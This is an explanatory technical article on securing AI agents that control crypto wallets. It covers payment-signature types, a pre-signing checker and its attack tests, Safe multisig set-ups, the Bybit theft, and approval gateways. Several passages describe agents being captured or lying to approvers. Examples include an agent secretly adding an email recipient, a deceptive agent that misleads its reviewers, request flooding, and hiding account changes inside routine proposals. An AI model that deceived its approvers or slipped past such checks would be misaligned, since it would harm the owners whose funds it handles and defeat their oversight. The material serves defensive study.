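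This definition may seem too strict. Under it, a shop breaks the mandate by withdrawing its 25 USDC straight to its account at an exchange, although most buyers wouldn't mind. You et al. therefore also tried a looser definition that counts such a transfer as a payment to the shop. Permit2 transfers and allowances can then pass if the shop is the spender, but ordinary permits still fail because their allowances never expire.

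ERC-3009 is best suited to paying a fixed bill. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) describes a signed message with a payer, a payee, an amount, a start time, an end time and a random number that the token contract accepts only once. Anyone can submit the message, but the money can only go to the payee. USDC supports ERC-3009, so the owner of the 1,000 USDC wallet could have the agent pay the translator's 20 USDC invoice with a message that expires within the hour.

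### Testing 2,130 signed objects

Closure is a checker of about 230 lines of Python that runs before the wallet signs. It works out an object's chain, asset, possible recipients, maximum total and time window, and compares them with the mandate. It trusts only contracts on a list of known code, and refuses any object that depends on another contract.

The test used 2,130 objects generated for mandates of between 1 and 500 dollars. Some were correct, while others contained a mistake or a trick, such as a look-alike address, an amount with the wrong number of decimals, a late deadline or a permit in place of a payment. The test then ran short attack programs against each object on a local copy of the relevant contracts, 62,979 programs in total. A program might submit a permit at once, wait 30 days and spend the allowance. An object counted as violating if any program produced a transfer outside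 the mandate. By this standard, 1,680 objects were violating and 450 were not.

One of the violating objects was a permit for 285.09 USDC. Its payee, amount and token were correct, and its deadline came well before the mandate's. An attack program submitted the permit immediately, then sent the full amount to the attacker's address 30 days after the mandate expired.

The same objects then went through Closure and several simpler checks that wallets and payment services use.

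| Check before signing | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate, and refuse anything that leaves an allowance | 630 |
| Compare payee, amount, token and chain with the mandate | 570 |
| The same comparison, plus the expiry date | 295 |
| Allow only listed addresses, and no unlimited allowances | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 good objects. The address list refused 108 of them, and it also accepted some bad ones.

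Simulation fails because it runs only the intended payment. Submitting a permit changes no balance, so the simulation shows no balance change. In Ghosh's tests, simulation failed because an attacker changed a contract after the check. Here the contracts stay the same, and the attacker only has to use the signature differently.

In the paper's central result, 265 violating objects passed both the comparison with expiry and the address list. They vary in severity. Ninety are permits, Permit2 transfers and Permit2 allowances that let the spender redirect the money or, with permits, take it late. Another 90 become valid before the mandate starts, so the right payee could receive the money too early. Fifty-five exceed the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, and the other 30 are pairs of authorizations for a single payment.

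These pairs could easily arise without an attacker. Suppose the agent signs an authorization for the translator's 20 USDC, receives no reply and signs another. Each authorization is correct by itself, but because their random numbers differ, the translator can use both and collect 40 USDC.

The tests also show that the loss from the same mistake depends on the type of permission signed. For example, suppose a USDC amount is written with eighteen decimal places instead of six. If the permission authorizes an exact payment, the payment fails because the wallet can't cover it. If it sets an allowance or a maximum, whoever holds the permission can take the entire 1,000 USDC.

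### What x402 checks, and for whom

An x402 service quotes a price, a payee address and a token. The buyer's program signs a payment to meet these requirements, and a company called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to the chain. In the basic scheme, which x402's *Exact* describes, the buyer signs for exactly the quoted price, by default through ERC-3009. In another scheme, which x402's *Payment Schemes* describes, the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Both kinds of payment can comply with a mandate, but the facilitator doesn't know the mandate and checks the payment against the seller's requirements.

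You et al. tested x402's checks on the 780 violating objects to which they apply. When the requirements came from the buyer's mandate, the checks accepted 120 objects, or 15%. They caught wrong addresses and amounts but missed payment deadlines that fell after the mandate expired, because they compare the deadline only with the current time. When a dishonest seller wrote the requirements to match the payment, the checks accepted 690 objects, or 88%.

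In this second case the facilitator has confirmed that the seller will be paid, which is what the seller needs. Suppose an intruder takes over the data supplier's website and replaces its payment address. The agent signs a payment to the new address, and the facilitator finds that the payment matches the requirements exactly. Only a check on the buyer's side, against an address that didn't come from the website, can stop the payment.

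Facilitators also make mistakes in the checks they are meant to perform. In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. Every one broke at least one of eight security rules. The most common flaws let customers avoid paying or ran up the facilitator's network fees, but in some attacks the customer paid and received nothing. The operators acknowledged the problems and introduced mitigations.

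A delegation can also authorize an x402 payment, but it is easy to forget to restrict the payee. The sample code in MetaMask's *Pay for an x402 API with Advanced Permissions* limits the permission to one hour and the price of one request, and lets only facilitators named by the seller use it. It doesn't specify a payee, so a dishonest facilitator could apparently send the money elsewhere, and a dishonest seller could name its own facilitator. The loss would be the price of one request, which is small for data but could be 50 USDC for a larger purchase.

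*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, repeats part of the comparison using the contract code that runs on Base, including Circle's USDC code. The test used 300 generated mandates for each type of signature. With permits, money could go to the wrong recipient and be spent late in all 300 cases, while neither happened with ERC-3009 payments.

ERC-3009 has a smaller gap: anyone who obtains the signature can submit it. The companion paper sampled 26,653 such payments on Base between May and November 2026 and found that 98.7% could be submitted by anyone with the signature. A stranger can't redirect the money but can delay it, usually by no more than about five minutes, because most authorizations expire soon. In 0.6% of the payments that could be decoded, the authorization had more than 30 days left. The signature also doesn't identify the order, so a seller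 that checks only the payee and amount might accept one payment for two purchases at the same price. The buyer's software can prevent this by deriving the authorization's random number from the order's terms, which lets the seller recompute it.

Closure worked with x402's standard client software in a small trial. The buyer had authorized up to 25 USDC to one shop, and a payment of 25 USDC went through. Closure then rejected a request to sign for 26 USDC, although the client's own limit was 40 USDC and the buyer still had 75 USDC. It also rejected a payment to another address.

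### The authors wrote the checker and the attacks

Closure's perfect score calls for some caution because the same people wrote the checker and the test. If they overlooked a way to misuse a signature, both Closure and the attack programs would probably miss it. They tried to reduce this risk with a fuzzer, a program that generates its own sequences of actions. The fuzzer attacked 71 of the objects and found violations in 49 of the 56 bad ones, but none in any that Closure had accepted. It wasn't fully independent, because it used their basic operations for submitting and spending.

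They also weakened Closure's rules in 22 ways, one at a time, and the tests detected 21 of the changes. The other made no practical difference. This is good evidence that the tests exercise Closure's existing rules, though this method can't reveal a rule that nobody thought of.

The stronger argument that the objects Closure accepts can't exceed the mandate is a proof. It assumes that the contracts on the trusted list do what their source code says, and that ordinary transfers execute as soon as the wallet sends them. In practice, transfers can execute later, so when the mandate has a deadline, the paper advises wallets to refuse ordinary transfers and use a payment type that expires.

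The percentages depend on which faults were selected for the test, with 30 objects generated for each combination of fault and family, so they don't measure how often agents make these mistakes. The result that should hold beyond this test is which types of signature can never be safe, because that follows from how the contracts work.

### What the signer has to know

The study excludes key theft, but even if nobody could steal the key because it was held in an enclave or split between two servers, it could still be used to sign the coffee permit. To prevent this, whatever approves the signature must check the permit against the mandate, and the agent must not be able to edit the mandate.

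The owner of the 1,000 USDC wallet should therefore write a Coinbase rule for x402 payments that accepts only the ERC-3009 payment message and rejects permits. A rule that checks only for the USDC contract, an approved address and an amount of up to 50 USDC could let a permit through if it treats the spender's address as the payee. With a smart-contract account, the delegation is itself a signed object, so the owner's wallet should make the same comparison before the owner signs it.

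The signer also needs the mandate in a form it can compare with the proposed payment. "Pay the translator 20 dollars today" has to be converted into a chain, a token contract, an address, 20,000,000 units and an end time. The address has to come from a list that the owner controls, because if the agent takes it from an email, the check will approve a payment to whatever address the sender wrote.

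Enforcing a daily limit also requires a running total of what the wallet has signed, because closure is assessed only for individual objects or pairs of objects. Under a limit of 50 USDC a day, an agent could obtain ten ERC-3009 authorizations for 50 USDC each before anyone submits the first. Adding up past payments from the blockchain would miss all ten. The signer therefore has to count each authorization against the limit when signing it, and can release that part of the budget only after the authorization has expired unused or the owner has cancelled it on-chain.

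## Several signers: Safe and the Bybit theft

Checking every signature against the owner's instructions is a lot to ask of one program or person. A multisig spreads that work across several signers by moving funds only after a set number of separate keys have signed. Safe is one of the best-known multisigs on Ethereum. The Block lists the Ethereum Foundation and Circle among Safe's users. The Safe Foundation reported in October 2026 that Safe accounts secured $57.64 billion in the third quarter.

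In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a Safe that belonged to the exchange Bybit, and they had every signature the account required. No AI agent took part, but the theft tested the custody model with real signers, real hardware and a capable attacker.

### How a Safe counts signatures

A Safe is a smart-contract account, so it has no private key. Its contract stores a list of addresses that may sign and the number of them that must approve a transaction, called the threshold. Safe calls these signers "owners", though they may be employees with no claim to the money.

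Suppose the wallet with 1,000 USDC is a Safe with three signers and a threshold of two, and the translator has sent the 20 USDC invoice. Two signers sign the details of the payment, and anyone can then submit the signatures to the chain. According to the Safe Foundation, the contract takes five steps:

1. It computes a hash of the transaction from the submitted details.
2. It verifies that each signer is on the current list.
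3. It checks each signature.
4. It compares the number of valid approvals with the threshold.
5. If everything is in order, it executes the payment. Otherwise the whole transaction reverses.

The signatures must be sorted by signer address so that the contract can easily detect a signer who appears twice. The hash covers the recipient, the amount, the data field and a counter, so nobody can use signatures for 20 USDC to move 1,000, or pay the same 20 USDC twice. But it doesn't include an expiry date. If two people approve a payment and then forget about it, anyone who has the signatures can submit it months later, unless another transaction has used the same counter value.

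A Safe transaction contains each signer's signature separately, so the owner can see whose keys approved a strange payment. A threshold signature doesn't show which parties took part.

Adding or removing a signer of a Safe takes a transaction that meets the current threshold. Once a removal executes, the removed key no longer works for that account. With a split key, the holders can issue new shares among themselves, but the private key stays the same, so former holders who kept enough old shares could still rebuild it.

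In exchange, the owner has to trust the Safe contract's code, as with any smart-contract account. The contract can also do more than count signatures, and one of its other abilities made the Bybit theft possible.

### What a captured agent can take

An agent can have one of several roles in a Safe, and the possible loss depends mostly on that role. In each case below, an attacker controls the agent, either by deceiving the model or by taking over its machine.

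In the most cautious arrangement, the agent can propose payments but cannot approve them. It prepares the transfer to the translator, and two of three people must sign it. A compromised agent can fill the queue with bad proposals, but it can take the 1,000 USDC only if two of those people approve one.

Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* makes the agent a signer. In its example, an agent and two people each have a key, and any two of the three can approve a payment. This saves work because only one person has to review each payment. But an attacker who controls the agent can take all the funds by fooling one person or stealing one person's key. Safe recommends three-of-five and five-of-seven as alternatives. With one agent among the signers, these would require at least two and four people, respectively.

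In that example, the agent's program also creates the account and fills in the list of signers. A compromised program could add another signer or set the threshold to one, so the owner should check the signers and the threshold on the chain before depositing money.

Some set-ups don't require a person's approval. Safe describes a two-of-four account in which two agents check and approve each other's transactions. If both run on the same model and read the same doctored email, a single attack could take over both agents and steal the 1,000 USDC. An account with an agent as its only signer is little safer than a private key in a file. Safe discourages this arrangement but notes that many projects use it for simplicity.

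An agent can also spend alone up to a limit, while larger payments need the usual signatures. Safe does this with its allowance module, a contract that the signers connect to the account. They register the agent's address as a spender and set an amount and a reset interval for each token. For the example wallet, the amount is 50,000,000 of USDC's smallest units (50 USDC), and the interval is 1,440 minutes (one day). Developers should check the resulting limit on the chain, because the sample code in Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* sets a limit of 1 USDC a day, but the text below it describes a limit of 10.

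The allowance has no payee list. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* warns that limits cap the amount per token and "do not restrict who the spender sends to". A captured agent can therefore send a stranger 50 USDC a day. The allowance resets at a fixed time, so, as with MetaMask's daily limit, the agent can send two days' allowance within seconds by spending just before and just after the reset.

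An owner who wants a payee list has to add one. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* suggests registering a smart contract, rather than the agent, as the spender. The contract would accept instructions from the agent's key and check that the payee is on the list of three before drawing on the allowance. The other option is a role module, which restricts a particular key to specified contracts, functions and recipients.

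| Agent's role | What a captured agent can take alone | What it can take with approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes, and two of three people sign | Nothing | 1,000 USDC, if it fools two people |
| One signer of a two-of-three | Nothing | 1,000 USDC, if it fools one person |
| Spender with an allowance | 50 USDC a day, sent to anyone | The rest, if it fools two people |
| Spender with an allowance and a payee list | 50 USDC a day, sent only to the three payees | The rest, if it fools two people |
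| Only signer | 1,000 USDC | No approval needed |

The rows for spenders assume that three people hold the signing keys and two of them must approve anything above the allowance.

### Why a module doesn't need signatures

The signers enable a module once, with a normal transaction that meets the threshold. After that, the module can execute transactions through the Safe without signatures, so the signers don't have to approve every payment. The Safe checks only that each request comes from an enabled module. Even if the account requires five of seven signers, nobody has to sign for the agent's first 50 USDC each day.

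The module enforces the 50 USDC limit. The Safe executes any transaction the module sends, including one that runs outside code with full access to the account's stored data. The Safe Foundation therefore warns that a malicious module can fully compromise a Safe. A badly written module could also let a captured agent take all 1,000 USDC, even though seven people hold the keys.

This makes Candide's approach attractive for a small wallet. If the owner's new payee-list contract has a flaw but is only a spender, the allowance module still limits the loss to 50 USDC a day. The same flaw in a custom module may put the whole balance at risk. The chain publishes an event whenever someone adds or removes a module, and setting up an alert for these events takes little effort.

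### Ledger's Agent Stack

The people who sign for a Safe often keep their private keys on hardware signers, small devices that show the transaction on their own screen and sign only after someone presses a button. Malicious software on the connected computer can send the device a bad transaction but can't extract the key or press the button.

Ledger, which makes such devices, released Ledger Agent Stack, an open-source toolkit for agents, in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), agents built with it can read balances and draft transactions on their own, but a person has to confirm sensitive actions on a Ledger device. The toolkit includes a command-line multisig program aimed at institutions. It also has device apps that encrypt an agent's secrets and control its access to services such as GitHub and the password manager 1Password.

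The toolkit suits an agent that only proposes payments. An attacker who copies the agent's machine gets no key to the 1,000 USDC. An attacker who compromises the agent's software can still move funds if the person with the device doesn't notice a bad transaction, although SC Media reports that the design prevents this. Bybit's signers also used Ledger devices, according to the blockchain security company BlockSec (2026).

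### From a developer's laptop to Bybit's wallet

Bybit kept ether in what it called a cold wallet, one whose keys stay off internet-connected machines. The wallet was a Safe account that needed three signatures. The signers approved transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a website for managing Safe accounts, and the attackers got in through that website.

| Date in February 2025 | What the attackers did |
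|---|---|
| 4th | Compromised the laptop of a Safe{Wallet} developer |
| 5th to 17th | Worked inside Safe's AWS account |
| 19th | Changed a JavaScript file that the website sends to its users' browsers |
| 21st | Obtained the signatures and took the money |

The developer had downloaded a software project that posed as a stock-investment simulator, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, which draws on an investigation by the security firm Sygnia. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had hijacked AWS session tokens. Because these temporary credentials are issued after a login, the attackers didn't have to pass multi-factor authentication. They also kept to the developer's working hours to avoid attention.

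*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft, but copies remained in the browser cache. The attackers deleted their malware and the command history from the laptop, and heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe's preliminary account still had gaps.

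The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

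### What the signers saw and what they signed

The altered website worked normally for everyone else. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the code did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer on the signer's screen.
2. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction.
3. It sent this transaction to the signer's wallet device for a signature.
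4. It put the original details back and attached the new signature to them, so that the next signer would also see the original transfer.

The signers therefore saw a routine transfer on the website. Rivas and colleagues had to infer this from the code, because Safe's server no longer returned the records for Bybit's wallet. BlockSec's account matches theirs.

The transaction on the devices contained a delegatecall, which runs another contract's code on the calling contract's data and lets that code change it. In an ordinary call, the other contract's code runs on that contract's own data. A Safe can make either kind of call if enough signers approve.

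A Safe account is a small contract that stores the address of the code it should use. The attackers had written a contract with a function called "transfer", a name token contracts also use. This function replaced the code address stored in the Safe and moved no tokens. When the attackers submitted the signed transaction, the Safe verified the three signatures and ran the function. From then on, the account used the attackers' code, which let them withdraw everything without further signatures.

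An attentive signer might have caught the change on the device. Bybit's usual transfers sent ether to another of its wallets with an ordinary call, but this one sent no ether and its operation type was 1, for delegatecall. However, Bybit had legitimately approved a similar delegatecall on 14 January. It isn't clear how much the devices displayed. Some hardware signers list the fields of a Safe transaction, while others show only a hash, so the signer can't read what they are approving. Even when the fields are listed, the data appears as a long hexadecimal string.

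The owner of the 1,000 USDC wallet would find this trick even harder to spot. Every USDC payment from a Safe sends zero ether to a contract and calls a function named "transfer", as the attackers' transaction did. On a device that shows undecoded fields, the main differences would be the contract's address and a 1 instead of a 0.

### Why three signatures gave no protection

The threshold worked as designed, since three people had signed the same transaction with three different keys. But all three relied on one website to see what they were signing, so the attackers needed to alter only that website. Unlike at Multichain, where one cloud account controlled many nodes, the signers at Bybit were separate people. Requiring four or five of them still wouldn't have helped if they had all trusted the same page.

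By breaking in at a supplier, the attackers also avoided Bybit's own defences. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the theft as a supply chain compromise. The attackers did not need a flaw in Safe's contracts, and no private key leaked.

Rivas and colleagues also blame the wallet's flexibility. Bybit only needed to send ether and tokens, and a simpler contract without delegatecalls would have made this attack impossible. A device could also have displayed that contract's messages in plain words. Rivas and colleagues add that an internal service could have checked the signed transaction against fixed rules. The service would have had to sit between the signers and the chain, because anyone with enough signatures can submit a transaction, and the attackers submitted this one themselves.

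### Approvals that match the action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, say that an approval protects an agent's action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. European payment rules already include the second condition. The code that a customer uses to confirm an online payment is valid only for the payee and amount that the customer saw.

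A Safe meets both conditions if the people's keys are out of the agent's reach, since each signature covers a hash of the whole transaction. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten popular toolkits for building agents and were able to test eight of them for whether an action could be changed after a person had approved it. In four, it could. An agent built with one of those four might send 1,000 USDC to a stranger after its owner had approved 20 for the translator.

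Bybit's approvals met both conditions, since the signers' keys were on separate devices and their signatures matched the executed transaction exactly. The approvals still failed because the signers lacked a trustworthy display. Kodathala and colleagues also require trusted software to generate the approval screen from the action itself and clearly mark any text from the agent as untrusted.

They built a system in which the agent sends each request to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway displays the request on the user's phone, the phone signs it, and the gateway executes only the version it has stored. In one test, an agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but secretly added another recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when they read the agent's description but refused it when they saw the gateway's version. Across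 all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

The improvement depends on the approver ignoring what the agent says. In simulations with a lying agent, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's description. The rate fell to 3% when the approver compared the trusted screen with the task, but stayed at 54% when the approver believed the agent's explanation at the bottom of that screen. Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so these figures show where approvals can fail, but not how often a person would miss something.

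The paper's gateway would have been vulnerable to the Bybit attack. The phone signs with a passkey, which doesn't display what it signs, so the user depends on the gateway's web page to show the payment. Someone who took over that page could show one payment and obtain a signature for another. The paper's proofs explicitly assume that the page shows the payment correctly. A hardware signer with its own screen avoids the problem, but only if it can decode the transaction. For the translator's invoice, the screen should show the translator's address and 20 USDC. If it shows only a hash, the user can compute the expected hash on another computer, with software from a different source, and compare the two.

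Even with a clear display, the signer has to work out what a signature permits. You et al. found that a permit with the right payee and amount can let the money go elsewhere. This applies to human signers as much as to software.

### What has changed since the theft

Safe first changed its server to reject signatures that don't match the transaction details submitted with them. In the theft, the malicious code had waited for each signer to sign, then attached the signature to different details, which the server had apparently accepted. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects such mismatches. This would have disrupted the attack as it happened, but an intruder who controls the website could still change what signers see.

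The later remedies rely on guards, which are contracts that a Safe calls before and after it executes a transaction. In November 2025, Safe (2025) announced an integration with the security company Hypernative. According to Safe, Hypernative's guard approves low-risk transactions, flags suspicious ones for review and blocks high-risk ones before they execute. The customer sets the rules but has to trust a single company, Hypernative, to apply them.

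Safenet spreads this trust among several organisations. Its beta began in April 2026 and included checks on delegatecalls, code upgrades, and changes to modules and guards, according to Bankless. The Safe Foundation launched the full version in October 2026. Independent checkers called Sentinels examine each proposed transaction for a fee, and validators approve those that pass. If the account has Safenet's guard installed, a transaction without this approval can't execute in the normal way.

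The guard checks the exact transaction on the chain, so its check doesn't depend on what a website has shown the signers. A rule against unknown delegatecalls would probably have stopped the Bybit transaction, and Safenet also flags addresses that imitate a usual payee's. The signers can overrule Safenet, but according to the Safe Foundation's *Overview*, written during the beta, this requires an additional approval and a waiting period. Attackers who control the website could try to trick the signers into giving that approval too, but the delay would give someone time to notice.

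Safenet has other limits. It supports Ethereum, Gnosis Chain and Arbitrum, so an owner who keeps the 1,000 USDC on Base can't use it yet. The beta's design tolerated up to a third of the validators acting dishonestly. The Safe Foundation describes Safenet as a check on transactions that signers approve, so the agent's small payments through an allowance module may not pass through it.

An AI agent can also do the checking. Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* describes one that reviews a Safe's transactions, submits a rejection for any that look malicious and can sign those it considers safe. Because the agent doesn't tire, it is useful as an extra signer. If the owner gives it an existing signer's place without raising the threshold, its judgment replaces a person's, and an attacker who deceives it gains a signature.

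### Delay and attention

Human approval is the most secure of Safe's set-ups for agents, but "not the fastest", because collecting signatures can take minutes or hours. This is fine for the translator's invoice and the hosting company's monthly bill, but a data supplier that expects an x402 payment before it answers a request would probably not wait that long.

Approving every payment also takes time. If the agent makes ten payments a day and two people approve each one, between them they read 7,300 requests a year. At a minute each, that takes about 122 hours to supervise spending of at most 18,250 USDC. If the agent is one of the two signers, it still takes 61 hours. Few owners would think this worthwhile, and most would soon approve requests without reading them.

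An attacker can make this worse by sending more requests. Kodathala and colleagues found that a single step by an agent could raise 20 approval requests in five of the toolkits they tested, and none of the seven they could measure limited the number. Their own system allows one open request per session and locks an agent out after three refusals, but repeated requests still eventually fooled their simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials.

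They also simulated approvers who grow less careful with each request. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no approvals and 35% when every action needed one. When only payment amounts and new payees needed approval, the rate was 31%, with far fewer interruptions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used actions that no longer required approval. The ranking depends on how quickly approvers tire, which had to be assumed.

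In the example wallet, an allowance lets the agent spend up to 50 USDC a day without asking. People decide about larger payments, new payees and changes to the account. These requests are rare enough for a signer to read each one properly, and careful reading matters more than adding another signer who approves requests without it.

### The five tests

The results below assume three people with keys on hardware signers, a threshold of two, and an agent that spends 50 USDC a day through the allowance module.

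If someone misleads the agent, it can pay a stranger up to 50 USDC a day, or 100 USDC in quick succession by paying just before and just after the daily limit resets. A payee list in a separate contract prevents payments to strangers, but the agent can still overpay the three listed payees. If the agent can only propose payments, misleading it causes no loss unless two people approve a bad payment.

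An attacker who copies the agent's machine gets the agent's key and the same allowance. Two signers can cancel the allowance, but the old limit applies until their transaction executes. The attacker gets none of the signers' keys, as long as nobody plugs a hardware signer into that machine and approves what it displays.

A dishonest employee at Safe has no key and can't move the money alone. At Bybit, however, control of Safe's website was enough to steal the money, because the signers trusted the site. The owner can defend against this by checking the signing device's screen, verifying the hash independently and using an onchain guard. Anyone who can change a module's code is a greater danger, because they don't need to fool the signers.

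Raising the limit or adding a payee takes two signatures, and the agent can provide neither. But the agent could hide the change in a routine-looking proposal, such as one that also pays the translator's invoice. If the agent were a signer, it would need only one careless person to approve the change. Signers should therefore review changes to the account separately from payments, and refuse any transaction that combines the two.

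When Safe's website and servers are offline, the account, the threshold and the allowance still work on the chain. Two signers can use other software to move the 1,000 USDC, and the agent can keep paying as long as it has ether for the fees. If one key is lost, the other two signers can replace it. If two are lost, nobody can meet the threshold, and the signers can't restore access without a recovery module. However, if the allowance has no payee list, the agent could still send the owner 50 USDC a day and recover the whole balance in 20 days.
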